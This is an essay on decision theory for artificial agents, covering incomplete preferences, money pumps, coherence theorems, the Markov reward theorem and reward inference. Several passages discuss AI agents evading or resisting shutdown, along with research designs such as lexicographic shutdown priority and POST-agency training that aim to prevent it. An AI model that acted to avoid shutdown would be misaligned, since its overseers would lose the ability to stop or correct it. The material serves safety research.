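Some designers of artificial agents want them to violate continuity. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, propose that an instruction to shut down should take absolute priority over an agent's other tasks, so that no amount of useful work could justify evading it. They represent these preferences with lexicographic utilities. If the agent is uncertain about what will happen, the candy problem occurs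 again, because the agent would give up any amount of useful work to make disobedience a trillionth less likely.

### Completeness

Suppose a scientist must choose between a project on malaria and a project on the earliest galaxies, and considers neither better than the other. If the scientist considered them equally good, a small bonus of the kind Savage suggests, say $1,000 for the malaria project's budget, would make the scientist prefer the malaria project. But the scientist may well still consider neither better, while agreeing that malaria with the bonus is better than malaria without it. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument. It suggests that the scientist has left the projects unranked rather than ranked them as equal.

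No utility function can represent this pattern. If having no preference between two options means they have equal utility, then the galaxies project has the same utility as the malaria project both with and without the bonus, so the bonus would add no utility. Wentworth and Lorell's *Why Not Subagents?* makes the same point with pizza toppings.

One could object that the scientist has a ranking but hasn't worked it out yet. Gustafsson takes a preference to be a disposition to rank two options when comparing them, just as a calculator can add two numbers without storing their sum. On this view, completeness doesn't require anyone to have compared everything. But some people think about two careers for years, learn everything relevant, and still find that adding a small bonus to one doesn't settle the choice, and they seem to have nothing left to work out.

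Someone who is forced to choose between two options may still be unable to rank them. Developers often train language models on the answers of people who must say which of two responses is better. Benavoli and colleagues prove that if someone can't compare the two responses, forcing a choice makes that person appear irrational in the data the system learns from, because they may pick differently on another day.

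The mathematician Robert Aumann developed expected utility theory without completeness in 1962. He considered completeness perhaps the most questionable of the axioms, because he found it hard to accept even as an ideal. His theorem still provides a utility function. If the agent prefers A to B, A has the higher expected utility, but A may also have the higher expected utility when the agent has not ranked the two. An agent that maximises this function therefore never chooses something it considers worse than an available alternative, but one cannot tell from the function which pairs the agent has left unranked.

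A set of utility functions does reveal this. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok proved in 2004 that, given independence and a form of continuity, there is a set of functions such that the agent considers A at least as good as B exactly when every function in the set gives A at least as high an expected value. For the scientist, two functions may be enough:

| | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
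| Malaria project | 8 | 4 |
| Malaria project with bonus | 8.1 | 4.1 |
| Galaxies project | 5 | 6 |

Both functions rank an option higher with the bonus than without it, but they rank malaria and galaxies differently. When beliefs are also indefinite, each member of the set can be a pair of functions, one for probabilities and one for values. The completeness axiom reduces the set to a single function, apart from the choice of zero and unit.

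Incomplete preferences can bring two principles of choice into conflict. Suppose a coin toss decides which project goes in the left envelope and which in the right, and the left envelope also contains $1,000. The left envelope seems better, because it gives the same chance of each project plus the money. But whichever way the coin landed, the scientist would not prefer the contents of the left envelope to those of the right. Francis and Gustafsson discuss both principles in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*. The first requires us to prefer a gamble that gives better prizes with the same probabilities. The second permits us not to prefer one gamble to another if we would not prefer its prize however things turned out. The set of functions satisfies the first principle, since both functions give the left envelope a higher average. An agent can therefore have incomplete preferences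 and still take the extra $1,000, but has to give up the second principle.

There is also a money pump for completeness. In its simple form, a scientist who holds the malaria project swaps it for the galaxies project, and then swaps that for the malaria project with $1,000 less. Neither swap goes against the scientist's preferences, but the two together lose $1,000. Nothing forces the scientist to make both swaps, so Gustafsson designs a scheme that does force a loss. The scientist holds the malaria project, and the offers come in this order:

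1. pay $1,000 to end the offers;
2. pay $2,000 to end the offers;
3. swap malaria for galaxies;
4. swap malaria for galaxies with $1,000 less.

At the fourth offer, the scientist might choose either option. Refusing the third offer could therefore lead to galaxies with $1,000 less and could not lead to anything better than galaxies, so a cautious scientist would accept it. At the second offer, the scientist might choose either malaria with $2,000 less or galaxies. Refusing the first offer could therefore cost $2,000 and could not lead to a preferred result. The scientist accepts the first offer and pays the $1,000, although refusing every offer would have kept the malaria project for free.

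### The dispute over coherence theorems

Many people who write about advanced AI believe mathematics has already shown that rational agents must satisfy the axioms. Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) presents several different results that support expected utility. On this view, an agent whose behaviour does not fit any utility function must be following a dominated strategy, meaning that another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Bales's *Will AI Avoid Exploitation* describes the prediction people draw from this, that highly capable AI systems will behave as if they maximise expected utility.

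In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) replies that no theorem establishes this. The von Neumann–Morgenstern and Savage theorems start from axioms and do not involve dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments show that certain beliefs lead people to accept bets that are sure to lose, so they concern beliefs rather than preferences. The complete class theorem concerns dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

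The dispute is partly about the word "coherence". A theorem connecting exploitation with one of the axioms is easy to prove. If an agent puts a price on every swap and never loses money on a series of swaps that ends where it began, then its preferences contain no cycles. But an agent can price every swap only if it can compare every pair of options, so the theorem assumes completeness. Thornley is right that the theorems don't rule out incomplete preferences, so the case against such preferences rests on Gustafsson's money pump.

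Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing an option that is worse than one you have already turned down. In the scheme with four offers, a scientist who has refused galaxies will not later accept galaxies with $1,000 less, and one who has refused to pay $1,000 will not pay $2,000. The scientist can then refuse the first offer without risking a loss. Thornley argues that the policy blocks every money pump for completeness, and that following it never requires agents who plan ahead to act against their preferences.

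Gustafsson's book rejects this kind of policy. By the fourth offer, the scientist can no longer take galaxies at full value, and Gustafsson argues that an offer that no longer exists shouldn't decide the matter when the scientist doesn't prefer malaria to the cheaper galaxies project. Thornley answers that Gustafsson is asking what rationality requires, while the claim about AI is a prediction. An artificial agent may well follow the policy, whether or not it has a reason to at that moment. I think Thornley has the stronger argument about prediction. Even as a standard of rationality, separability is less convincing here than it was for cycles, since the scientist never has to choose a less preferred option.

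Wentworth and Lorell raise a different worry, that agents with incomplete preferences will follow dominated strategies. Such agents can lose out even when nobody is trying to exploit them. Suppose a scientist values health benefits and scientific insight, with no fixed rate of exchange between them. A funder will offer one of two choices with equal probability. The first is between 10 points of health and 1 point of insight, and the second is between 1 point of health and 10 points of insight. The scientist may be unable to rank the options in either pair. Taking insight in the first case and health in the second gives an average of half a point of each. Doing the opposite gives an average of five points of each, which is better in both respects.

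*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) gives a rule that avoids such losses. The agent compares whole plans, discards any that are worse than another available plan, and picks freely among the rest. As it acts, it also avoids plans that were worse than an alternative available at an earlier stage. Petersen proves that agents who follow this rule and plan ahead avoid both forced and unforced losses, even under uncertainty. Their preferences must be free of certain cycles but don't have to be complete.

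Such an agent may still end up behaving as if its preferences were complete. In the funder example, the scientist can avoid the loss by valuing a point of insight at anything from a tenth of a point of health to ten points. But if the scientist had to plan for many such choices, with insight and health traded at different rates, avoiding losses would require valuing insight at close to a single rate. An observer who saw only the resulting choices could then describe them with one utility function.

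Petersen argues that this doesn't complete the preferences. Once a mule that can't compare hay with water sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could equally well have gone to the water. Petersen also proves that when options appear that the agent had not foreseen, some options always remain unranked in practice. This seems right about preferences, but it leaves room for the claim that an agent acts as if it maximises a function. That claim concerns behaviour, and the agent's behaviour within one plan may fit a function that the agent picked arbitrarily.

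Even a successful money-pump argument would not show that real agents satisfy the axioms. Gustafsson's argument doesn't require agents ever to meet an exploiter, because he thinks the rationality of preferences can't depend on luck. A prediction about behaviour, however, does depend on what agents are likely to meet. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) describes coherence as a pressure that may be too weak to matter. An agent will correct its preferences only if it can detect the problem, expects large enough losses, wants to avoid them by becoming more consistent, and is able to change its preferences. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Tarsney assumes expected utility maximisation to prove the paper's theorems, but doubts that training will produce it by eliminating agents that suffer sure losses.

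### Agents built to have incomplete preferences

Researchers have since deliberately tried to create agents that violate completeness. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have preferences only between courses of events of the same length. Such an agent has no reason to resist shutdown, because it does not prefer longer courses of events to shorter ones. Thornley proves that, under further conditions, the agent still maximises expected utility but ignores how likely each length is.

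*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an experiment in which Cullen and colleagues trained agents of this kind in small grid worlds. The agents collect coins and can press a button that makes the game last longer. The researchers measured how evenly the agents spread their probabilities over the possible game lengths, and how many coins they collected relative to the maximum possible for that length. The agents came close to the maximum on both measures.

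Thorstad objects that the second measure hides a large loss. Suppose the short game offers one coin and the long game offers 100. An agent that always chooses the long game gets 100 coins. One that chooses each length half the time averages 50.5 coins but still gets a perfect score for usefulness. The gap between the two agents grows without limit as the long game offers more coins. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from the expected number of coins an agent collects.

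The behaviour that Thorstad criticises is also the evidence that these agents leave the lengths unranked. If they considered two lengths equally good, they would choose the long game as soon as it offered an extra coin, but they keep randomising, as we would expect from the small-improvement argument. They show that training can produce capable behaviour that fits incomplete preferences, at least in small worlds. They also show that an agent may miss opportunities because of those preferences, even if nobody can exploit it.

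### How much of the premise survives

Transitivity is the best supported of the four axioms. Agents with cyclic preferences lose even when they look ahead, and can avoid this only by choosing what they like less or by changing their preferences. If some options are unranked, a weaker condition may be enough. Bradley (2015) argues in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* that rationality requires only that no chain of "at least as good" comparisons containing a strict preference leads back to its start. Any preferences that meet this condition can be extended to a complete and transitive ranking.

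Independence is a reasonable requirement for agents who care only about what can still happen. Agents who also care about the overall shape of a gamble need a risk function as well as utilities to describe their preferences, and they no longer maximise an expected value. Dropping continuity changes less, because the agent still maximises expected utilities, but an ordered list of them instead of one. This may make no difference to most choices that people face.

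Completeness is the weakest part of the premise. The small-improvement argument makes it doubtful that agents' actual preferences are complete, and Thornley's and Petersen's rules show that agents can avoid exploitation without completeness. If completeness fails and the other axioms hold, a set of utility functions describes the agent's preferences. The agent avoids any option that has lower utility than some single alternative under every function in the set. Where the functions give conflicting rankings, the agent's preferences don't determine its choice.

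## From a score for whole outcomes to a reward for each step

A utility function scores whole outcomes. If each outcome is a history of 20 steps, an agent with 10 possible observations and 10 possible actions has 10⁴⁰ outcomes to score. A reward function that depends only on the latest step needs 100 numbers, one for each pair of an observation and an action. Adding up these rewards over each history can produce very few of the possible utility functions, so an agent can have a utility function without having a reward function of this kind.

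Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that one can treat any goal as an attempt to maximise the expected total of a single number, the reward, which the agent receives at each step. Whether this is true depends on how much of the past the reward may reflect.

### Rewards that depend on the whole history

If a reward may depend on everything that has happened so far, it is easy to get one from a utility function. The reward for a step is the utility of the history after it minus the utility of the history before it. In the notation of Bowling and colleagues, the reward for step t after history h is

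r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h),

where h·t means h followed by t. Suppose a scientist's unfinished project has a utility of 0 at the start, 0.2 after a successful pilot study, 0.1 after a failed replication and 0.7 after a partial explanation. The three rewards are 0.2, −0.1 and 0.6, which add up to 0.7. The intermediate utilities always cancel, so the total equals the final utility whenever the starting utility is 0.

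The drawback is that the same step can earn different rewards after different histories. The first replication of a result may be worth a lot and the tenth nothing, so whoever calculates the reward has to know how many came before. In general, calculating the reward requires a complete record of the past, which may be more than any real agent or observer can keep. If rewards can depend on the whole history, the reward hypothesis follows from the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms alone and adds almost nothing to them.

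The hypothesis becomes more demanding if the reward must be Markov, meaning it depends only on the latest step. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives several reasons to focus on this case. Markov rewards are standard in reinforcement learning, and they match the idea in economics and biology that a state of affairs has some immediate worth. Rewards that depend on history are also hard to learn, because the number of possible histories grows quickly with their length.

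Other researchers keep the more general score for whole outcomes. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, start from AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises its total reward in an unknown environment, and replace the total with a utility function on whole histories. They then have to decide what a history is worth if it breaks off early, for example because the agent dies. Under a sum of rewards, such a history is worth the reward the agent collected before it ended. A utility function can assign it a much higher or lower value.

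### The fifth axiom

Bowling and colleagues worked out which preferences a Markov reward can represent. The preferences must satisfy the four standard axioms and a fifth, called temporal γ-indifference.

The fifth axiom is about the sizes of preferences, which one can compare without using numbers. If an even chance of A or D is exactly as good as an even chance of B or C, then A is better than B by as much as C is better than D. Uneven chances can express other ratios, such as one difference being nine-tenths of another.

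The axiom requires that putting the same step t in front of two histories multiplies the difference between them by a factor γ(t), which is between 0 and 1 and depends only on t. When the factor is 1, the axiom says that for any two histories h₁ and h₂,

½(t·h₁) + ½h₂ ∼ ½(t·h₂) + ½h₁.

For example, suppose a coin toss decides whether a scientist spends next month at a telescope or marking exams, and a day of filling in forms will come before one of the two. If γ is 1 for that day, the scientist doesn't mind which month it delays. A scientist who would rather delay the marking violates the axiom with γ = 1, but may satisfy it with a smaller γ.

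The Markov reward theorem states that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when each step has a reward r(t) and a factor γ(t) such that

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h),

where the empty history has utility 0 and the agent ranks lotteries by expected utility. The proof is short. The first four axioms supply a utility function, and we can choose its zero so that the empty history scores 0. Let r(t) be the utility of the history that consists of t alone. By the fifth axiom, the difference between t·h and t is γ(t) times the difference between h and the empty history. So u(t·h) − r(t) = γ(t)u(h), which is the formula.

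Applying the formula repeatedly gives the utility of a longer history. With a factor of 0.9 at every step, rewards of 2, −1 and 4 give a utility of 2 + 0.9 × (−1) + 0.81 × 4 = 4.34. This is ordinary discounting, in which later rewards count for less. If every factor is 1, utility is the plain sum of the rewards. A factor of 0 excludes all later rewards, as at the end of a game.

We can also calculate the two numbers for a step once we know some utilities. If a day of fieldwork has utility 4 and two such days in a row have utility 7.6, then the reward is 4 and the factor is 0.9, because 4 + 0.9 × 4 = 7.6. The only arbitrary choice left is the unit. We can add 10 to the utility of every outcome without changing any choices, but adding 10 to the reward for every step would make longer histories more attractive.

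Two earlier papers came close to this result. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) derived a similar formula from seven axioms and gave an example of reasonable-looking preferences that no constant discount factor fits. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) showed that an agent that ignores the past when comparing futures needs a reward and a multiplier for each step, and that a plain sum of rewards requires a stronger condition.

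The theorem settles the reward hypothesis by listing the conditions under which it holds. It also covers goals that come from someone other than the agent. A designer who cares about things the agent never observes can apply the theorem to the designer's own observations and send the agent the resulting rewards. But the theorem does not show that anyone's goals meet the conditions. The doubts about completeness and independence still apply, and a goal can also fail the fifth axiom.

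### A goal that needs memory

A technician tests one sample in the morning and another in the afternoon, and can use test X or test Y each time. The laboratory wants the technician to use both tests that day, in either order. A utility function for this goal assigns 1 if the technician uses both tests and 0 otherwise. A Markov reward can depend on the time of day and the current test, but not on the earlier test. The morning rewards are m(X) and m(Y), and the afternoon rewards are a(X) and a(Y).

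| Morning | Afternoon | Acceptable? | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Y | yes | m(X) + a(Y) |
| Y | X | yes | m(Y) + a(X) |
| X | X | no | m(X) + a(X) |
| Y | Y | no | m(Y) + a(Y) |

The totals for the two acceptable days add up to m(X) + m(Y) + a(X) + a(Y), and so do the totals for the two unacceptable days. So no Markov reward can score both acceptable days higher than both unacceptable ones, because that would make the first sum larger.

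Discounting doesn't help, because the fifth axiom allows an earlier step to shrink the difference between two continuations but never to reverse it. The laboratory's morning test does reverse it, since in the afternoon the laboratory prefers whichever of X and Y it didn't test that morning.

Adding memory solves this problem. If the technician leaves a note of the morning's test on the bench, the afternoon's observation includes the note. The reward can then be 1 for an afternoon test that differs from the note and 0 for everything else, so it depends only on the latest step. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh suggest the same remedy for goals of this kind in general. Here the note needs to record only one of two letters. For a goal that depends on every detail of the past, the note would have to be the entire laboratory notebook, and the reward would again depend on the whole history. *History-Dependent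 Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) develops axioms for preferences that vary with the past. Under one of them, a plan is at least as good as another now if its continuation is at least as good in every situation that could come next.

The technician's problem has the same structure as an example by Abel and colleagues. They also describe an agent on a grid that should always move in the same direction, no matter which. Four policies are acceptable, one for each direction, but no Markov reward based on the agent's position makes all four better than every other policy.

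To find out how common such failures are, Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and tested 200 sets for each setting. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable Markov reward, and failures became more common as the acceptable policies became less alike. The results also depended on whether all acceptable policies had to score equally. Suppose the laboratory objects only to using Y twice. A reward of 1 for each use of X gives the acceptable days totals of 2, 1 and 1, and the unacceptable day a total of 0. But any rewards that made the three acceptable days equal would also make X and Y equally good at both times, so the unacceptable day would tie with the rest.

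Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable Markov reward for a given environment or shows that none exists. Some goals have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both.

### A goal with a budget

Suppose a laboratory director wants as many findings as possible, as long as spending stays within budget on average. Bowling and colleagues give an example with this structure, in which an agent chooses between L and R twice. The numbers below are theirs, but the labels "findings" and "budget balance" are added for illustration.

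| History | Findings | Budget balance |
|---|---|---|
| LL | 1 | −1 |
| LR | 0 | −1 |
| RL | 1 | −1 |
| RR | 0 | 1 |

Let A be an even chance of RL or RR. The director prefers A to LL because A breaks even on average and LL overspends. Suppose we now mix each in equal parts with RR, which has a surplus.

| Option | Average findings | Average balance | Within budget? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | yes |
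| LL | 1 | −1 | no |
| half A, half RR | 0.25 | 0.5 | yes |
| half LL, half RR | 0.5 | 0 | yes |

After mixing, both options are within budget and the one with LL has more findings, so the director's preference reverses. This violates independence. The reversal happens because the possible surplus from RR covers the possible overspending from LL.

The director's plans can also change for no apparent reason. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the laboratory must do RR or may choose between A and LL. Before the toss, the director plans to choose LL. If the coin then allows a choice, a surplus from RR is no longer possible, and the director prefers A. Bowling and colleagues think this is much harder to defend than rejecting independence, because pasts that never happened shouldn't affect what to do next. Their requirement is close to the separability assumption in Gustafsson's money-pump arguments,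 so people who reject that assumption will probably reject this one too. If the average covers many real projects, however, the surpluses are part of the history, and the director can keep a running balance.

Adding a penalty for overspending doesn't solve the problem. Suppose each unit of overspending subtracts p from the score and each unit of surplus adds p. LL then scores 1 − p and RR scores p. If p is below ½, the agent always overspends, and if p is above ½, it never produces a finding. At exactly ½, LL and RR tie, so the agent has no reason to choose the even mixture that gives the most findings within the budget.

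### Risk and randomness

An agent may also care about how much its total reward varies. In an example by Bowling and colleagues, the agent first receives a reward of 0 or 1 by chance, then chooses to add 0 or 1. Suppose the two first rewards are equally likely and the agent's score is its average total minus three times the variance. If it always adds 1, its total is 1 or 2, with an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, so it scores 0.75. If it adds 1 after a 0 and 0 after a 1, its total is always 1, so it scores 1. The better plan therefore depends on the first reward, but a Markov reward for the second step can't depend on that reward.

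Bowling and colleagues attribute this to the fifth axiom and fix it by adding memory. This produces the right behaviour in the example, but penalising variance also violates independence. The agent prefers a certain total of 1, which scores 1, to an even chance of 1 or 2, which scores 0.75. If we mix each option in equal parts with a certain total of 2, the first mixture scores 0.75 and the second about 1.19, so the preference reverses. Memory alone cannot fix this, because the theorem also requires the other four axioms.

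Some cautious agents do satisfy all five axioms. Suppose each point an agent collects adds half as much utility as the one before, so that one point has utility ½, two points ¾ and three points ⅞. The agent prefers one point for certain to an even chance of none or two, which has an expected utility of ⅜. These utilities fit the theorem if a step that yields a point has a reward of ½ and a factor of ½, and a step that yields nothing has a reward of 0 and a factor of 1. Two points then have a utility of ½ + ½ × ½ = ¾.

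Some reinforcement learning methods give agents a bonus for choosing unpredictably. With this bonus, tossing a coin between two equally good actions scores higher than choosing either one outright. This violates the independence axiom if the agent's own coin tosses count as lotteries. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) avoids the conflict by applying the axiom only to randomness from the environment.

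### Several objectives

Bowling and colleagues also discuss a self-driving taxi that has to balance safety, punctuality and energy use. If the designer is willing to trade these off at fixed rates, a single reward can combine them without violating any axiom. If safety takes absolute priority, continuity fails and the agent needs a list of rewards, compared in order of priority. If the designer has no settled rates, completeness fails.

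Using several rewards makes it possible to express more goals. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, proves that, apart from degenerate cases, every set of acceptable deterministic policies can be picked out by a Markov reward with several components. For the technician, one component could count uses of X and the other uses of Y, and a day would be acceptable if both counts were at least 1. Bowling and colleagues point out that this extra flexibility always requires giving up at least one axiom.

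Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, drop the assumption of completeness. They study systems that learn from people's comparisons of two courses of events, and they let people answer that the two are incomparable, for example because one is faster and the other safer. Developers usually discard such answers, but Drago and colleagues use them as evidence of a conflict between objectives. The system learns a reward with several components, which usually leads to a set of policies that no other policy beats on every objective, instead of one best policy. Learning also becomes harder, because with two or more objectives, no model that meets their requirements has a convex error function. A method that improves its fit in small steps may therefore get stuck before reaching the best fit.

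### Rewards as a notation for preferences

Abel and Ho compare rewards to the syntax of a language and preferences to its meaning. A reward of 7 has meaning only through a rule for combining rewards and the preferences that the totals represent. Two different reward functions can mean the same thing, just as "Rex chased the cat" and "the cat was chased by Rex" describe the same event.

Abel and Ho give the example of a runner who wants to finish a marathon in under four hours and sets an extra goal of improving on the previous day's time. If the runner gets a point for every minute gained since yesterday, they could earn points forever by alternating slow and fast days, without any lasting progress. Taking away a point for every minute lost solves this, because the points then add up to the overall improvement. The intermediate times cancel, just as the intermediate utilities did in the scientist's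 project. Abel and Ho cite a 1999 proof by Ng and colleagues that extra rewards may change which behaviour is best unless they have this form.

On this view, it makes little sense to ask which of several equivalent reward functions is the real one, but some are easier to use than others. Markov rewards are popular partly because an agent can plan with them efficiently by working backwards one step at a time.

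### Goals from evolution

Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, name the reward hypothesis as one of three assumptions that have shaped the field. Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, respond from a biological perspective. They accept the Markov reward theorem but argue that living things have goals that violate its axioms.

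Their first argument concerns completeness. Organisms have to survive long enough to reproduce, which is a threshold to reach rather than a quantity to maximise. Grass and grasshoppers reach it in different ways, and there is no common scale on which one is better. But completeness only requires each agent to rank its own possible outcomes, so it doesn't require a scale for comparing grass with grasshoppers. A utility function can also represent a threshold by assigning 1 to reaching it and 0 to missing it.

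The argument against independence is stronger. Temperature, water and acidity all have lethal limits, so Hamidi and Deacon think an animal's drives work more like constraints than like quantities to maximise. They agree that one reward can combine several drives, even if their relative importance changes with circumstances. Their difficult case is an animal that gathers as much food as it can while keeping its risk of death below some level. This is a limit on an average, like the director's budget, so it can lead to the same reversals. An animal that treats death as a very bad outcome would also avoid most dangers without violating independence. Researchers would have to observe how animals trade food against danger at many different odds to tell the two apart.

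Hamidi and Deacon also cite evidence that individual dopamine neurons respond to different features of a reward, and that artificial agents made of several competing "selves" outperform agents with a single reward in complex, changing environments. These findings suggest that separate signals help with learning. They don't rule out describing an agent's preferences with a single reward function, because an agent can use several signals internally and still rank outcomes consistently.

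## In what sense the reward function is unknown

An agent whose preferences satisfy the axioms has a reward function, but it doesn't follow that anyone knows what the function is. People who call it unknown may mean any of four things.

Calling the reward function unknown may mean that the agent can use it but cannot state it. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (De Peuter and Kaski, 2023) gives the example of an architect who knows how to design houses but has different clients each time. The goal in such work is usually tacit. The architect may see at once that moving the staircase improves a plan, yet be unable to describe accurately what makes a plan good.

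A function can also be too large to write down. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes how researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate what travellers want from a route, including how they weigh traffic and distance against hills, safety and scenery. Recommendations based on the resulting function improved route quality by 16 to 24%, but the function has 360 million parameters, which would take more than eleven years to read aloud at one per second.

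Sometimes the reward function is simple, but the evidence fits several possible functions. Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017), in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, imagine that Alice orders a boxed lunch with an eggplant sandwich and a cookie. If no other box contains eggplant, she may love eggplant. But if no other box contains a cookie either, she may have wanted only the cookie.

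Finally, there may be no settled function to find. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) cites an experiment by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. It is hard to see how such a price could reflect a value the buyer already had. Only unsettled preferences like these cast doubt on whether a function exists at all.

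### Different rewards, same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000) studied the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* and characterised every reward function for which a given policy is optimal. A policy π is optimal if, in every state s, the action it chooses has at least as high an expected total as any other action a:

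Q(s, π(s)) ≥ Q(s, a),

where Q(s, a) is the expected discounted reward from taking a once and following π afterwards. Now let every reward be 0. Every Q is then 0 and the condition becomes 0 ≥ 0, which holds for any policy. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out, a reward of zero everywhere is therefore always one of the solutions. An agent with this reward function is indifferent between everything, and its behaviour is an arbitrary choice among ties.

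Ng and Russell excluded this solution by looking for the reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This rule selects a reward function but provides no evidence that it is the agent's, since the agent might care only slightly about the difference between the policies.

A less obvious ambiguity comes from reward shaping, which changes the rewards for single steps without changing which policies are best. Shaping assigns a number Φ to each state, with 0 for the final one, and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(state) to the reward for each step, where γ is the discount factor. Suppose a scientist's project has three states: an idea, pilot data and a published paper, which ends the project. The discount factor is 0.9, and Φ is 4 for the idea, 10 for the pilot data and 0 for the paper.

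| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the idea at once | 5 | 5 + 0 − 4 = 1 |
| Run a pilot | −1 | −1 + 9 − 4 = 4 |
| Repeat the pilot | −1 | −1 + 9 − 10 = −2 |
| Write up the pilot data | 10 | 10 + 0 − 10 = 0 |

The totals for three plans are as follows.

| Plan | Original total | Shaped total |
|---|---|---|
| Publish at once | 5 | 1 |
| Run a pilot, then write up | −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8 | 4 + 0.9 × 0 = 4 |
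| Run a pilot, repeat it, then write up | −1 − 0.9 + 0.81 × 10 = 6.2 | 4 − 1.8 + 0 = 2.2 |

Every total falls by 4, so running one pilot and writing it up is still best. The fall always equals Φ for the starting state, because the Φ values of later states cancel, as the runner's intermediate times did in the marathon example.

With the original rewards, the scientist dislikes pilots and values publication, whereas with the shaped rewards, the scientist enjoys the first pilot and gets nothing from writing it up. Both descriptions predict the same behaviour and the same preferences between complete projects, so an observer cannot tell whether the scientist loves laboratory work or only puts up with it.

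Optimal behaviour reveals even less about the reward function, because a person who always makes the best choice never shows how bad the alternatives are. In the original rewards, publishing at once could be worth just under 8 or minus a million, and the scientist would still run the pilot.

### Wants and mistakes

These ambiguities arise even if the agent pursues its reward function perfectly. People pursue theirs imperfectly, which adds another ambiguity. A scientist who misses every grant deadline may want grants but plan badly, or may not want them. Armstrong and Mindermann show that we cannot tell which is true from behaviour alone.

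"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" describes an agent by a reward function R and a planner p, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill and biases. An observer sees only the policy, π = p(R). Even if the observer knows this policy perfectly, every possible reward function fits it, because one possible planner ignores its input and always produces π.

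Most of these explanations look absurd, so one might hope to exclude them with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. They argue that simplicity fails for the following reasons:

1. Any planner and reward function that fit the behaviour also generate it. Their program therefore can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself.
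2. Some absurd explanations are hardly longer than the policy. For example, the agent might have a reward of zero everywhere and a planner that always outputs π. Such explanations are among the simplest available.
3. A reasonable explanation needs extra information. It has to specify, for instance, how strongly an irrelevant number affects a person's bids, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. It is therefore probably longer.

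Any explanation that combines a planner with a reward function R also has a counterpart that uses −R and a planner that reverses the sign of its input before doing what the original planner did. The two reversals cancel, so the behaviour is the same in every situation, and the program is only slightly longer. For example, someone who looks both ways before crossing the road might want to be run over but systematically choose actions that make it less likely.

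The first two steps have proofs, which assume a programming language that can express operations such as reversing a sign in a few lines. The third is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by noting that judgements of rationality vary between cultures, and that nobody has found a simple procedure for inferring people's goals from their behaviour. But even if the conjecture is false, simplicity would still barely favour a person's real goals over their exact opposites.

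A helper that could not tell these explanations apart might do great harm. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever policy the helper follows, under some reward function its loss compared with the best policy is at least half the largest loss possible. Observation can't rule out that reward function, because every reward function fits the observed behaviour.

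Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem starts from preferences, but an observer has to infer them from behaviour. Revealed preference theory does this by assuming that people choose what they prefer. Armstrong and Mindermann object that failing to achieve a goal does not mean that someone wanted to fail. They conclude that an observer needs what they call normative assumptions, about which goals are likely and what counts as approximately rational, and that these can't come from observation alone.

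People evidently share some assumptions of this kind, since they often agree about what others want. In an experiment by Jern and colleagues, participants ranked 47 choices by how strongly each suggested a preference for one type of candy. They ranked highest the choice to take a single piece of that candy and turn down one piece each of four other types. Choosing it together with three other candies, instead of one different candy, ranked low, since almost anyone would do that. The rankings matched a model that infers preferences from choices. In a later experiment, participants did not expect others to maximise utility perfectly.

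### What further evidence can recover

A common assumption is that people make mistakes less often when those mistakes lose more value. In a standard formula, the probability of choosing action a in state s is proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)), where a higher β means fewer mistakes. Suppose β is 1 and the scientist can either run a pilot worth 8 in total or publish at once for 5. The scientist then runs the pilot about 95% of the time. An observer who sees this frequency can calculate the difference of 3 if they know β. Otherwise, they can't rule out a difference of 6 with a β of ½, which gives the same frequency.

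The formula also doesn't determine whether the unusual choices are mistakes. Rawat and Rust explain that economists arrived at it by assuming that people always choose what is best for them, but for reasons the researcher cannot fully see. Computer scientists arrived at it by giving the agent a bonus for varying its behaviour.

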